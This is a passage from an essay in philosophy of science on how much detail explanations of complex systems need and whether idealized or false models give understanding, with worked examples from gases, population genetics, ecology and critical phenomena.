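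Experiments like these can show what people look for and how badly they judge their own knowledge, but not which order is basic, because looking for broad and stable relationships makes sense on either account. They bear more directly on Kitcher's view that children absorb causal ideas from the beliefs and language of earlier generations. Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble reported in 1987 that six-month-old infants respond differently to the reversal of a film in which one brick knocks another into motion than to the reversal of a similar film with a pause at the moment of contact. If infants of that age already see one thing as acting on another, they didn't learn to do so from their ancestors' theories. Kitcher could reply that his claim concerns what justifies causal beliefs, and that an infant's impression needs justification as much as any other belief. That reply would protect his claim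 about justification, but it would give up his account of how children acquire causal ideas, which is the part an experiment could test.

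## How much detail an explanation of a complex system needs

A mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, fills a container. Opening a valve to an empty container of the same size lets the gas spread through both, and if its temperature stays the same, its pressure halves. In principle, a causal explanation could follow every molecule through every collision, but nobody could do this in practice because a molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even a complete record of the actual paths would omit the fact that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure.

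Almost any paths would have produced the same pressure. The exceptions include paths that keep all the molecules in the first container. With 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all there at a given moment is ½ to the power of 100, or about one in 10³⁰. With a mole of gas, the chance is one in a number with about 2 × 10²³ digits. Someone who knows these odds can see that the pressure didn't depend on the particular paths, which a list of the paths wouldn't reveal.

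Physicists usually make general assumptions about how fast the molecules move and how they collide, and derive an equation for the gas as a whole. Salmon seems to deny that the gas laws explain anything, because for him the individual molecules are causal processes and the gas is not. He would presumably accept the physicists' derivation, but the derivation doesn't trace any individual molecule either, so he needs to say how much tracing is enough.

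Kitcher makes a similar point about births. Suppose a city's hospitals record close to 1.04 boys for every girl over a century. The full causal history of this ratio involves a huge number of sperm, eggs and pregnancies, but Kitcher thinks none of that detail belongs in the explanation. He explains the ratio by saying that natural selection favours equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age. More boys than girls die before that age, so more boys have to be born.

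Selection favours equal numbers of men and women because every child has one father and one mother. If 100 men and 200 women have 600 children between them, the men have six each on average and the women three. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and if the tendency is heritable it will spread until men are no longer scarce. If women are scarce, the same reasoning applies to daughters. The population therefore approaches an equal ratio whichever sex is scarce at the start, whatever happens in any particular pregnancy.

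Some causal details still matter. R. A. Fisher, who gave the sex-ratio argument its classic form in 1930, reasoned about how much parents invest in raising each sex. In his version, deaths affect the sex ratio at birth that selection favours only if they happen while the parents are still raising the child. Kitcher's summary counts all deaths before reproduction, so it needs correcting. The correction concerns when parents stop investing in their children, not individual conceptions.

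Kitcher's other example is a party trick in which a telephone cord seems to be knotted around a pair of scissors. The scissors come free only if the person starts with a certain twist. A record of one person's tugs would show how the tangle got worse, but not that every attempt without the twist was bound to fail. Kitcher concedes that causal theorists could widen their account to include constraints on a whole class of processes. The wider account would allow the explanations he prefers, but it wouldn't exclude the long lists of causal details, and he leaves open whether an account of explanation should exclude them.

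### Taking a system apart

Mechanists have their own reasons for leaving out detail. Many of these reasons come from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that complex systems tend to be *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions within each component are stronger than those between components. Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If some cubicles start out warmer than others, the temperature soon evens out within each room, but differences between rooms last much longer. To predict how heat moves between the rooms over the next day, we need only each room's average temperature.

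Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems to be common, with a parable about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. Each watch has 1,000 parts. One watchmaker assembles them in a single sequence, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable units of ten parts, combines these into units of a hundred, and combines those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption at each step, the first watchmaker needs more than two million steps on average to finish a watch, while the second needs about 1,200. Simon argued that evolution will favour systems with stable subassemblies for similar reasons.

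Researchers can study a nearly decomposable system piece by piece. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two strategies for doing so in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). *Decomposition* means dividing what the system does into simpler operations, and *localization* means assigning these operations to particular parts. In 1897, for example, Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol without living cells. He attributed the whole process to a single substance he called zymase. Biochemists later found that the process involves about a dozen reactions, each with its own enzyme, and that some of these reactions regenerate substances that earlier ones use up. Buchner had correctly located the process in the juice, but he had not decomposed it far enough.

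Researchers sometimes have to abandon localization because the operation they are looking for is spread across the system. Near-decomposability can also fail, since a large, uniform network of simple units may have no natural components between the single unit and the whole. A mechanist can still describe the units and their connections, but there are no intermediate components whose internal states can be averaged.

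### Which details count

Mechanists disagree about how much of a mechanism an explanation must describe. A standard case is the account of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations describe how easily charged particles cross the cell's membrane as its voltage changes. For potassium, the conductance *g* is

*g* = *g*max × *n*⁴

where *n* varies between 0 and 1 at a rate that depends on the voltage. When *n* is 0.5, the membrane conducts about 6 percent of its maximum, and when *n* is 0.9, about 66 percent. The equations reproduce the shape and speed of the impulse very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know which molecules open and close to let the particles through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Craver therefore considers their model a "mechanism sketch" and not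 a fully satisfactory explanation.

Arnon Levy sees the omission as a strength. The current across the membrane depends on what proportion of its many channels are open, not on which ones are open or exactly how each one opens. A model that represents this proportion therefore has enough detail to explain the impulse.

Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* that some explanations should describe only which parts affect which others. They draw on research into *network motifs*, small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks. In one such motif, protein X switches on the genes for proteins Y and Z, but the gene for Z also requires Y. Suppose Y takes 30 minutes to reach half its maximum, the level required to make Z. If a signal activates X for only ten minutes, Y reaches about a fifth of its maximum and the cell makes no Z. If the signal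 lasts two hours, the cell starts making Z after half an hour and stops as soon as the signal ends, because making Z also requires active X. The circuit does not respond to brief signals, but it responds quickly when a long one ends. Uri Alon's group found this behaviour in the genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose, but any other molecules with the same connections and similar rates would behave the same way.

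In 2020, Craver and David M. Kaplan, a philosopher of neuroscience, denied holding the view that more detail always makes an explanation better, which critics often attribute to Craver. They require only that a model of a mechanism convey some information about the parts, activities and organization behind the phenomenon. Beyond that, an explanation improves as it includes more *relevant* details, and which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. The molecular structure of a potassium channel helps explain why the channel opens at one voltage and not another. But once we know how the conductance varies with voltage, the molecular structure may add nothing to an explanation of why the impulse travels along the nerve instead of dying out.

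Nobody on either side wants irrelevant details, so the remaining question is whether scientists leave them out only for convenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) argues that even an ideally complete explanation involves abstraction, because part of its job is to pick out the components and causal powers that produce a general phenomenon. That seems right for the circuit with X, Y and Z. A biologist with unlimited time and space could list every atom in the three proteins and still not explain the circuit without describing how the proteins are connected.

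### Strevens's procedure

Relevance now has to carry most of the weight, so mechanists need a way of deciding what is relevant. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposes a procedure for identifying *difference-makers*, the causal factors without which the phenomenon, described at the chosen level, would not have followed. It goes like this:

1. Start with a causal model of the event. This is a set of true premises that entail that the event happens, in a derivation that follows the direction of the causal influences.
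2. Remove any premise that the entailment doesn't need.
3. Replace each remaining premise with a weaker, more abstract one, as long as the premises together still entail the event.
4. Stop when any further step would break the entailment, or would group together processes that are physically too different.

Suppose a grey half-kilogram rock hits a window at 10 metres per second, and the window breaks. The initial model includes everything that influences the rock, even the tiny gravitational pull of Mars. We can remove Mars and the rock's colour because the remaining premises still entail that the window breaks. The rock's energy is ½ × 0.5 × 10² = 25 joules, but if any hard object that hits this pane with at least 5 joules will break it, we can replace the exact mass and speed with "at least 5 joules". If we weaken this to "at least 1 joule", the premises no longer entail that the window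 breaks. The explanation is therefore that a hard object hit a fragile pane with at least 5 joules.

Which details belong in an explanation depends on what we want to explain. To explain why the window broke into exactly these pieces, we have to include the rock's shape, speed and point of impact. Strevens can therefore treat the gas and the window in the same way. The exact paths of the molecules make a difference to where each molecule ends up, but not to the final pressure. Because the procedure starts from causal influences, it never derives a flagpole's height from its shadow.

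The last step is needed because a sonic boom can also break a window. Without it, we could weaken the premise to "either a hard object hit the pane hard enough or a sonic boom did", which still entails the breaking. Strevens therefore requires a model to be *cohesive*, meaning that the processes it covers must be neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. Impacts by slightly different rocks are neighbours, but a rock's impact and a sonic boom are not.

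It isn't always clear how to apply this requirement. Suppose Billy's rock breaks a bottle just before Suzy's identical rock reaches the same spot. If the two throws were neighbours, we could weaken the premise to "one of the two rocks arrived", and Suzy's throw would be as relevant as Billy's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Strevens therefore seems committed to saying that the throws are not neighbours, even if they differ only slightly in timing. Yet he treats aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility as neighbours. Both judgments may be correct, but he needs a principle that yields them.

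Cohesion also causes trouble in ecology. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and their prey change together. Let prey multiply at a rate *a* when there are no predators, and let each predator remove them at a rate *b*. Let predators die at a rate *c*, and let each prey animal add to their growth at a rate *d*. The numbers rise and fall in cycles, with these long-run averages:

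average prey = *c* / *d*, average predators = *a* / *b*

If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.01, *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.001, the averages are 300 prey and 50 predators. If a farmer then sprays an insecticide that kills both at an extra rate of 0.1, *a* falls to 0.4 and *c* rises to 0.4. The spraying therefore increases the prey, which is the pest, to an average of 400 and reduces the predators to an average of 40.

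The predator-prey equations apply both to lions and zebras and to spiders and flies, although these systems differ greatly in their fundamental physics. Strevens replies that such explanations rely on a *framework*. Ecologists assume that predators catch prey at a certain rate and explain what follows from this. The explanation is acceptable within the framework, but it becomes deeper if one also explains the rate for a particular pair of species. Angela Potochnik objects that ecologists who use the equations don't seem to regard them as shallow. That is a fair observation about ecologists, but it doesn't explain why very different systems behave alike, which is the puzzle behind Strevens's requirement. A derivation that applies to all of them may leave the similarity looking like a coincidence.

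### One curve for eight fluids

Physics has an especially striking case of this. If a sealed vessel contains a liquid and its vapour, heating makes the liquid less dense and the vapour denser. At the *critical point*, the two densities become equal and the boundary between them disappears. This happens at about 44 degrees above absolute zero for neon and about 290 degrees for xenon. Malik (2021), in *Simple models and understanding in science*, reproduces a graph that E. A. Guggenheim published in 1945, in which he divided each temperature *T* by the fluid's critical temperature *T*c and each density by the fluid's critical density. The data for eight fluids, including neon, xenon and methane, fell close to a single curve. The gap between the liquid's density and the vapour's, measured in units of the critical density, is roughly

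gap = 3.5 × (1 − *T*/*T*c)^(1/3)

At 1 percent below the critical temperature, the gap between liquid and vapor density is about 0.75 times the critical density for each of the fluids, and at 0.1 percent below it is 0.35 times. The gap shrinks as a power of the distance to the critical temperature, and later work put the exponent close to the critical point nearer to 0.33 than to exactly one third. The same exponent describes how magnetization disappears in certain magnets as they warm.

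Someone could derive neon's behaviour from the forces between neon atoms, and xenon's from the forces between xenon atoms, and still not know why the exponents are the same. Robert Batterman treats this as a separate question from why any one fluid behaves as it does. He argues that physicists answer it with *renormalization*, a technique for replacing small groups of neighbouring parts with single averaged parts, working out how the averaged parts interact, and repeating the process. Most of the differences between the fluids shrink with each repetition. The features that remain include the number of dimensions of space and the symmetries of the system, which determine the exponent. The calculation therefore shows why the other details don't affect it.

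### Coarse-graining a row of magnets

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbours tend to point the same way, and *K* measures the strength of this tendency relative to the random jostling of heat. Each neighbouring pair multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^*K* if the two point the same way and by e^−*K* if they point opposite ways.

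To *coarse-grain* the chain, we remove every second magnet. Take a magnet between two others and add up the contributions from its two possible directions:

- If the outer two agree with each other, the total is e^2*K* + e^−2*K*, which is 2 cosh 2*K* by the definition of the function cosh.
- If the outer two disagree, the middle magnet agrees with exactly one of them whichever way it points, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2.

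Agreement between the outer magnets is therefore cosh 2*K* times as heavily weighted as disagreement. After the middle magnet is gone, the outer two are neighbours in a shorter chain with a new coupling *K*′, which weights agreement e^2*K*′ times as heavily as disagreement. Setting the two ratios equal gives

*K*′ = ½ ln cosh 2*K*

If *K* is 1, the new coupling is about 0.66. Repeating the step gives 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. A chain that starts at 2 takes more steps, passing through 1.65, 1.31, 0.96, 0.63, 0.32 and 0.10 before it reaches 0.01. By then each remaining magnet stands for 128 of the original ones. The chains began with different couplings, but at this scale both look like rows of magnets that don't affect each other.

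This chain has no critical point at any temperature above absolute zero, because the coupling shrinks towards zero from any finite starting value. It shows only how repeated coarse-graining erases differences, not why fluids share an exponent. For that we need a system with a critical point, such as a two-dimensional grid of magnets, which has a critical coupling of about 0.44. Under coarse-graining, the grid's coupling shrinks if it starts below this value and grows if it starts above it. A grid that starts exactly at the critical value looks the same at large scales after every step.

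Near the critical value, each coarse-graining step halves the apparent size of everything and doubles the grid's distance from criticality. Halving a grid's distance from its critical temperature therefore doubles the typical size of its patches of aligned magnets, which fixes one of the exponents. Coarse-graining also creates new interactions between magnets that aren't neighbours, so the full calculation has to include many couplings. Differences in most of these couplings fade as the steps are repeated, so two materials that differ only in those couplings have the same exponents.

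Renormalization, like Strevens's procedure, discards whatever makes no difference. But it groups fluids with magnets, whose fundamental physics isn't obviously similar, so it is unclear whether the result meets his requirement of cohesion. Some philosophers conclude that renormalization explanations aren't causal, because they retain so few causal details. Sullivan (2019) calls this the "irrelevancy approach" and argues that the reasons for classifying these explanations as noncausal fail. One experiment supports her doubts. In 1984 H. K. Kim and M. H. W. Chan measured the exponent for methane in a layer one molecule thick on graphite and found it close to 1/8, as the theory predicts for two dimensions. For ordinary methane it is about 1/3. An experimenter can thus change the exponent by changing the number of dimensions in which the molecules move, which is the kind of dependence that interventionists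 look for.

### Minimal models

Physicists also explain how real fluids flow with models whose particles move very differently from real molecules. In a *lattice gas*, particles hop one step at a time along the lines of a hexagonal grid and change direction when they meet. Unlike real molecules, they can move in only six directions. The rules conserve the number of particles and their total momentum. Averaged over many particles, the flow through a channel is fastest in the middle and falls off towards the walls along a parabola, as it does in water or oil.

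Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such models explain the behavior of real fluids when we can show that the model and the fluids belong to the same *universality class*, a set of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite their physical differences. The model and the fluids do share some features, such as interactions that are local and conserve momentum. But listing these features doesn't explain why the phenomenon requires them, why all the other details are irrelevant, or why such different systems share them. Batterman and Rice hold that the explanation comes from answering these questions, which is done by showing that the systems belong to the same class. The model can then stand in for any of the fluids. They treat Fisher's argument about the sex ratio in the same way, as a simple model that can stand in for many species with very different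 ways of reproducing.

Marc Lange defended the common-features view against them in 2015, arguing mainly that belonging to the same universality class is a feature the model shares with the fluids. The history of lattice gases seems to support him. A version from the 1970s used a square grid, which isn't symmetrical enough to reproduce ordinary fluid flow. The hexagonal version works because it shares the symmetry that matters. Sharing a class is also a relation that holds equally in both directions. If it were enough for explanation, the behaviour of water would explain that of the lattice gas just as well as the reverse, and either would explain the behaviour of oil.

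Batterman and Rice can reply that scientists need the analysis of irrelevance to discover which shared features matter. The lattice gas shares so many features with water that nobody could have picked out the right ones just by comparing the two. This is a good account of how scientists come to know that the model explains, but Lange can accept it and still say that the model explains because of the shared features.

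In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Povich (2018) argues that renormalization can't answer the three questions by itself. For example, a calculation may show that local interactions are necessary without showing why water and oil molecules both interact locally. He also thinks the model can explain without answers to all three. On his account, it explains by showing what the phenomenon depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. His view keeps the mechanists' idea that explanations must identify real dependence, but gives up the claim that they always describe mechanisms.

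*Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defends minimal models by pointing to scientific practice. Researchers who want to explain a pattern that appears in many systems often build a simple model in the same universality class instead of looking for a common mechanism. They do this in the study of *active matter*, meaning systems such as bacterial swarms whose members use their own energy to move. But outside the physics of critical points, it can be hard to prove that a model and its targets belong to the same class. Physicists disagreed for years about whether the particles in a standard model of flocking align gradually or abruptly as the noise decreases, a question that class membership is supposed to settle.

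Malik reads minimal models as providing a "local" kind of unification, since they connect systems within one class and not across the whole of science. This reading suits the examples well. Renormalization shows from the physics that neon and xenon are alike in this respect, whereas Kitcher had to take the community's judgments of similarity as given. The unification therefore depends on facts about which differences have effects, and a causal theorist will regard these as causal facts.

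### What no longer matters once something else is fixed

Woodward explains irrelevance without appealing to cohesion or universality classes. The speeds of the molecules in a gas affect its pressure, since doubling them all would quadruple it. But if we hold the volume, the temperature and the number of molecules fixed, almost any change to the individual positions and speeds leaves the pressure the same. Woodward calls this *conditional irrelevance*. A set of detailed variables is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, given some other variables, if those other variables affect the outcome and, once interventions have fixed their values, changes in the details make no further difference.

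This condition is useful because it can fail. Doctors once used total cholesterol to predict heart disease, but the total combines two main types, LDL and HDL. High LDL raises the risk, while high HDL is associated with a lower risk. A person with 170 units of LDL and 30 of HDL has the same total as a person with 130 and 70, but a higher risk. The amounts of each type are still relevant after the total is fixed, so an explanation in terms of total cholesterol leaves out too much. An explanation in terms of LDL and HDL is better, and researchers can test whether finer distinctions also matter.

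On this account, experiments and calculations determine how much detail an explanation needs, and the answer depends on the outcome being explained. The positions of individual molecules are irrelevant to the pressure on the wall of a flask, but they determine which way a speck of dust floating inside it will jerk next. Conditional irrelevance also doesn't require systems that share higher-level variables to be physically similar, so the physical differences between lions and spiders are no objection to using the Lotka-Volterra equations for both.

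The definition doesn't explain why the details stop mattering. An experimenter could discover by trial and error that a gas's pressure depends only on its volume, temperature and number of molecules, without knowing why. Statistical mechanics explains this for gases, as renormalization does for critical points. In ecology and economics, researchers often have to rely on trial and error, so they can't be sure that a detail that made no difference in the cases they tested will make none in the next.

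## Whether a model known to be false can give understanding

A model can leave out details that make no difference without being false, but some models also rely on assumptions that nobody believes. Population geneticists derive the spread of a trait by assuming an infinite population, and physicists derive the gas laws by assuming that molecules have no size and never collide. Explanations are supposed to be true, yet people who learn these models seem to understand heredity and gases better than before.

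The puzzle arises for both accounts. Kitcher's explanatory store allows only premises that the community accepts, and no community accepts that a population is infinite. His allowance for new premises doesn't help, since scientists never come to believe this one. Mechanists say that an explanation should describe real parts and real causes. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, quotes Craver and David M. Kaplan as saying that idealization is compatible with this aim, because models can represent a mechanism more or less accurately. That works for a slightly inaccurate model, but describing a population of 5,000 animals as infinite is more than slightly inaccurate.

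### Three reasons to idealize

Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), classifies idealizations by the reason for the distortion:

- *Galilean idealization* makes a problem easier to solve. Scientists expect to remove the distortion once they have better mathematics or faster computers.
- *Minimalist idealization* keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. Since nothing relevant is missing, scientists have no reason to put the rest back later.
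- *Multiple-model idealization* uses several models that contradict one another, each of which captures part of a system's causal structure. Scientists don't expect one of them to turn out best.

Love and Nathan (2015) note in *The Idealization of Causation in Mechanistic Explanation* that a Galilean and a minimalist could use the same model and differ only in how they justify it. The infinite population can be an idealization of any of the three kinds. One geneticist may assume it because she has no computer and needs to keep the algebra manageable, another because chance had a negligible effect, and a third because she uses it alongside a separate model of chance.

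### Drift in large and small populations

*Genetic drift* is a change in how common an allele is that comes about by chance, because some organisms happen to leave more offspring than others. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the gene copies in a population of *N* organisms are allele *A*. Each organism has two copies, so the next generation has 2*N*. The simplest model treats each of these as a random draw from the parents' copies. The number of *A* copies then has variance 2*Np*(1 − *p*), and their frequency, which is that number divided by 2*N*, has

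variance = *p*(1 − *p*) / 2*N*

If *p* is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.05 for a population of 50, 0.005 for a population of 5,000, and zero for an infinite population.

Suppose *A* is also useful, so each copy leaves on average 10 percent more descendants than a copy of the alternative. In an infinite population, the frequency of *A* rises in one generation from 0.5 to 0.55 / 1.05, or about 0.524. In a population of 5,000, it will very probably be between 0.514 and 0.534 after one generation, and the chance that *A* becomes rarer is about one in a million. In a population of 50, *A* has more than a one-in-four chance of becoming rarer despite its advantage.

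So assuming an infinite population is harmless when explaining why *A* became more common among the 5,000. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes how some philosophers test whether a false assumption is harmless by replacing it with the correct one and checking whether the predictions change much. Replacing infinity with 5,000 hardly changes them, but replacing it with 50 changes them a lot.

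For other questions, assuming an infinite population removes the cause that explains the result. In 1956 Peter Buri published an experiment with 107 small populations of fruit flies, breeding each new generation of each population from 16 flies. Two alleles for eye colour started out equally common. After 19 generations, more than half of the populations had lost one allele or the other. A model with infinite populations and no selection predicts that all 107 would still have both alleles at a frequency of 0.5, because it leaves out drift, the one cause that explains why the populations came to differ. The drift formula predicts the results far better, but it is an idealization too, since it assumes that every fly has the same chance of leaving offspring. Real flies differ in that chance, and Buri's populations drifted faster than the formula predicts for 16 flies.

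### False assumptions as markers

Strevens holds that a good idealization is false only about factors that make no difference. For the 5,000 organisms, his procedure for removing detail would stop at a premise like "the population was large". The geneticist instead writes "infinite", an extreme value that Strevens thinks marks drift as irrelevant. If drift weren't mentioned, a reader might wonder whether the geneticist had forgotten it. On this view the model explains through what is true in it, because it shares a complete set of difference-makers with the real population.

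The account fits the population of 5,000 and correctly excludes the infinite model of Buri's flies. Intermediate cases are harder. In a population of 500, the standard deviation of *A*'s frequency is about 0.016, so *A* might easily rise to 0.51 instead of the 0.524 that the infinite model predicts. Drift would then have made a difference, because it lowered the frequency by 0.014. Strevens can say that the infinite model explains only why *A* became more common, not why it reached 0.51. But a biologist may want to know how much selection contributed to the result. The answer, a rise of 0.024, comes from the infinite model, even though that model ignores drift.

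In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik uses cases like this to argue that scientists may also idealize difference-makers. Every event has many causes, which often affect one another, and people can follow only simple patterns. Scientists therefore look for *causal patterns*, regularities with limited scope and exceptions that show how changing one thing would change another. For her, understanding a phenomenon means grasping a causal pattern that the phenomenon embodies and that bears on what the person wants to know. A can of hairspray heating up in a parked car embodies the gas law, which relates its temperature to its pressure. It also embodies the greenhouse effect, because sunlight gets in through the windows more easily than heat gets out. Which pattern helps depends on whether someone is asking about the can or the car.

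Potochnik describes idealization in science as "rampant and unchecked", and concludes that science ultimately aims at understanding, even when that means departing from the truth. Even "unchecked" idealization has limits, because a false assumption is acceptable only if its distance from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the model and the model's purpose. For example, a model can assume an infinite population to show what selection does, but not to show what drift does. If the model is meant to include all the important influences on a trait, the assumption is acceptable only if drift wasn't one of them.

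The same is true of the assumption that molecules never collide. In 1858 the meteorologist Christophorus Buys Ballot objected that if molecules moved at hundreds of metres per second, as the kinetic theory held, a smell should cross a room almost at once. Rudolf Clausius answered that molecules keep colliding and changing direction. Ignoring these collisions does no harm when deriving the pressure of a thin gas, but it would make the slow spread of a smell inexplicable.

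In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of Potochnik's book, Currie doubts that outright falsehoods are as common as she thinks. His main example is a model of how large the biggest animal on an island can be, given the island's area, whether the animal eats plants or meat, and whether it is warm-blooded. The model implies that the Indonesian island of Flores could support a warm-blooded top carnivore of only about 5 kilograms. The Komodo dragon, which lives there, can reach 70 kilograms because a cold-blooded animal needs much less food. The model ignores changes in coastline over geological time, but this may be abstraction rather than misrepresentation. Similarly, a model that gives a trait one fixed effect on survival may just describe the average.

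Currie also suggests that a geneticist who writes "infinite population" may be stating something true, that selection tends to spread fitter traits through a population. The statement is about the pattern, which any actual population follows imperfectly. Potochnik accepts that scientists have knowledge of causal patterns, so she is closer to defenders of truth than her slogan implies. They can agree that the model is false of the animals but true of the pattern. They still disagree about whether the false assumption itself contributes to the understanding.

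### Samples and skills

Catherine Elgin argues that a model known to be false can give understanding. In *True Enough* (2017) she compares models with samples. A tailor's swatch *exemplifies* the colour and weave of the cloth, which means that it has them and draws attention to them. It also has a size and a zigzag edge, but these are irrelevant to the suit. An idealized model likewise exemplifies features that it shares with its target, and its falsehoods make those features stand out. Since she thinks these falsehoods are part of scientists' understanding, she concludes that understanding only has to be true enough for its purpose.

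Rice objects that some useful models don't share the important features with anything real. His example is the Hardy-Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. If a fraction *p* of the gene copies are of one allele and *q* of the other, then after one generation the genotypes occur in the proportions

*p*² : 2*pq* : *q*²

and they keep these proportions from then on. With *p* = 0.6, the proportions are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The first allele's share of the next generation is 0.36 plus half of 0.48, which is 0.6 again. This solved a real problem for Darwin's followers. If offspring were a blend of their parents, random mating would halve the variation in every generation, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten, and selection would soon have nothing to work on. The model shows how variation can last.

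Rice says that no real population has the stable proportions that the model exemplifies. Elgin could answer that real populations share a different feature with the model. In both, alleles pass from parent to offspring without blending, which is why variation lasts. This answer seems good, but it relies on something true about real populations, which brings her view closer to views on which understanding requires truth.

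Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is *intelligible* to them, meaning that they have the skills to work with it. One sign of this is that they can see roughly what will happen without an exact calculation. Somebody who pictures a gas as tiny flying balls can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, since faster balls hit the walls harder and more often. The picture doesn't have to be accurate. In 2017, de Regt and Victor Gijsbers proposed that a theory or model need not be true but must be effective, which means that it reliably leads to such things as correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful new ideas.

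De Regt is surely right that understanding takes skill, and Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, report wide agreement among philosophers that rote learners can't reason with what they recite. But it doesn't follow that skill with a false theory is enough. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the earth at the centre, were for a long time skilled and successful at predicting where Mars would appear and when it would seem to reverse direction. But they were wrong about why it seems to reverse, which is that the earth overtakes it on an inner orbit. De Regt can say that they understood Mars's motion to some degree, but most people would prefer to say only that they could predict it.

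### The truths around the falsehood

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) argue in *Idealizations and Understanding* that in all of the standard examples, the false part of an idealization is merely convenient because it makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable. They think any understanding people gain comes from the parts that are at least approximately true. They apply this argument to the ideal gas law.

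They first identify the convenience. Statistical mechanics assigns a weight to every possible state of a gas and adds the weights up. If the *N* molecules don't interact, each has the whole volume *V* to itself, so the total is proportional to *V* multiplied by itself *N* times. The pressure *P* depends on how the logarithm of this total changes with volume, and a line of calculus gives

*PV* = *NkT*

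where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Assuming no interactions shortens the derivation and makes it obvious that interactions don't matter to the result.

They then remove the idealization. Without it, physicists can derive the *virial equation*:

*PV* / *NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

The term with *B* covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with *C* covers interactions among three, and so on. In a thin gas *V* is large, so these terms are close to zero and the ideal gas law remains. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the first correction is about half a percent at ordinary atmospheric pressure and about 5 percent at ten times that pressure. A physicist who works from this equation learns, without assuming anything false, that interactions are irrelevant in a thin gas.

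The false assumption led to a true belief about what is irrelevant only because the correction terms are tiny. If they had been large, the same assumption would have misled people.

Defenders of idealization may answer that the falsehood has some value for understanding, because without the simple model scientists might never have noticed that interactions are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa reply with a silly case in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by pretending that molecules are a society that has banished him. The pretence helps them, but hardly anybody would call it a contribution to physics. It also isn't always good for something to stand out, since propaganda stands out too.

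This reply seems fair against anyone who credits a falsehood with whatever true belief it happens to cause, but it is less convincing against de Regt. If nobody could follow the accurate derivation, it would not help anybody understand gases, and the simple model would then seem to provide more than "convenience". Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that nobody has yet described a case their account can't handle, and that the burden of proof is on those who think false models offer more.

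Insa Lawler defends a related view, on which scientists extract true information from a false model. The false assumption helps them obtain the information but isn't part of what they then understand. This explains how a geneticist can use a model that assumes an infinite population without believing that any real population is infinite.

### When a model doesn't come apart

Rice agrees that understanding requires truth, but he doesn't think the truth has to be in some part of the model. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) rejects the common assumption that philosophers can divide a model into accurate parts, which account for its success, and inaccurate parts, which distort only what is irrelevant. On Rice's account, people understand a phenomenon when they have true information about how it would or wouldn't change if features of the system were different, and can fit this information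 into a larger body of mostly true beliefs. A model that is wrong almost everywhere might still provide such information.

The Hardy-Weinberg model is one of his main examples, but Sullivan and Khalifa could easily answer it. In a randomly mating population of *N* organisms, drift removes on average 1/(2*N*) of the variation in each generation. For 5,000 organisms that is 0.01 percent, compared with 50 percent under blending inheritance. So a geneticist can show from a true premise about population size that Mendelian inheritance preserves variation. Accounting for selection and migration would require further terms, which population geneticists routinely add.

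His other main example is stronger. Physicists have more than thirty models of the atomic nucleus, which contradict one another about what it is like. The liquid-drop model treats protons and neutrons as tightly coupled, like molecules in a drop of water, and helps explain how a heavy nucleus splits. The shell model treats them as moving almost independently, and helps explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable. Elgin thinks that a nucleus can share some properties with a drop and others with a set of shells. Rice replies, following Margaret Morrison, that the models make incompatible assumptions about how strongly the particles affect each other's motion. He suggests that each model gives true information about what would happen under a different range of changes. All of this information can be true even though the models contradict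 one another.

It is hard to know which of a false model's answers to trust. The liquid-drop model gives no reason to expect anything special at 82 neutrons, and physicists learned where it goes wrong by measuring nuclei. Rice regards knowing which answers to trust as the most pressing problem for his view. Part of his answer is that a false model and a real system can belong to the same universality class, but, as with minimal models, this is often hard to prove. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have demanded too much of *de-idealization*, the practice of checking a model by relating it to something more realistic. Drawing on examples from physics, they propose several ways to do this without removing every false assumption. If they are right, scientists can have grounds for trusting a model even when nobody can write down the accurate version.

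### Idealized causes inside a mechanism

A mechanist might hope to confine idealization to the background and describe the causes themselves correctly. Love and Nathan argue that biologists don't do this even for gene expression, one of the best-understood mechanisms there is. A typical diagram shows a single *transcription factor*, a protein that helps switch on a gene, attached to the DNA, with an arrow leading to the gene's product. The diagram is wrong in three ways:

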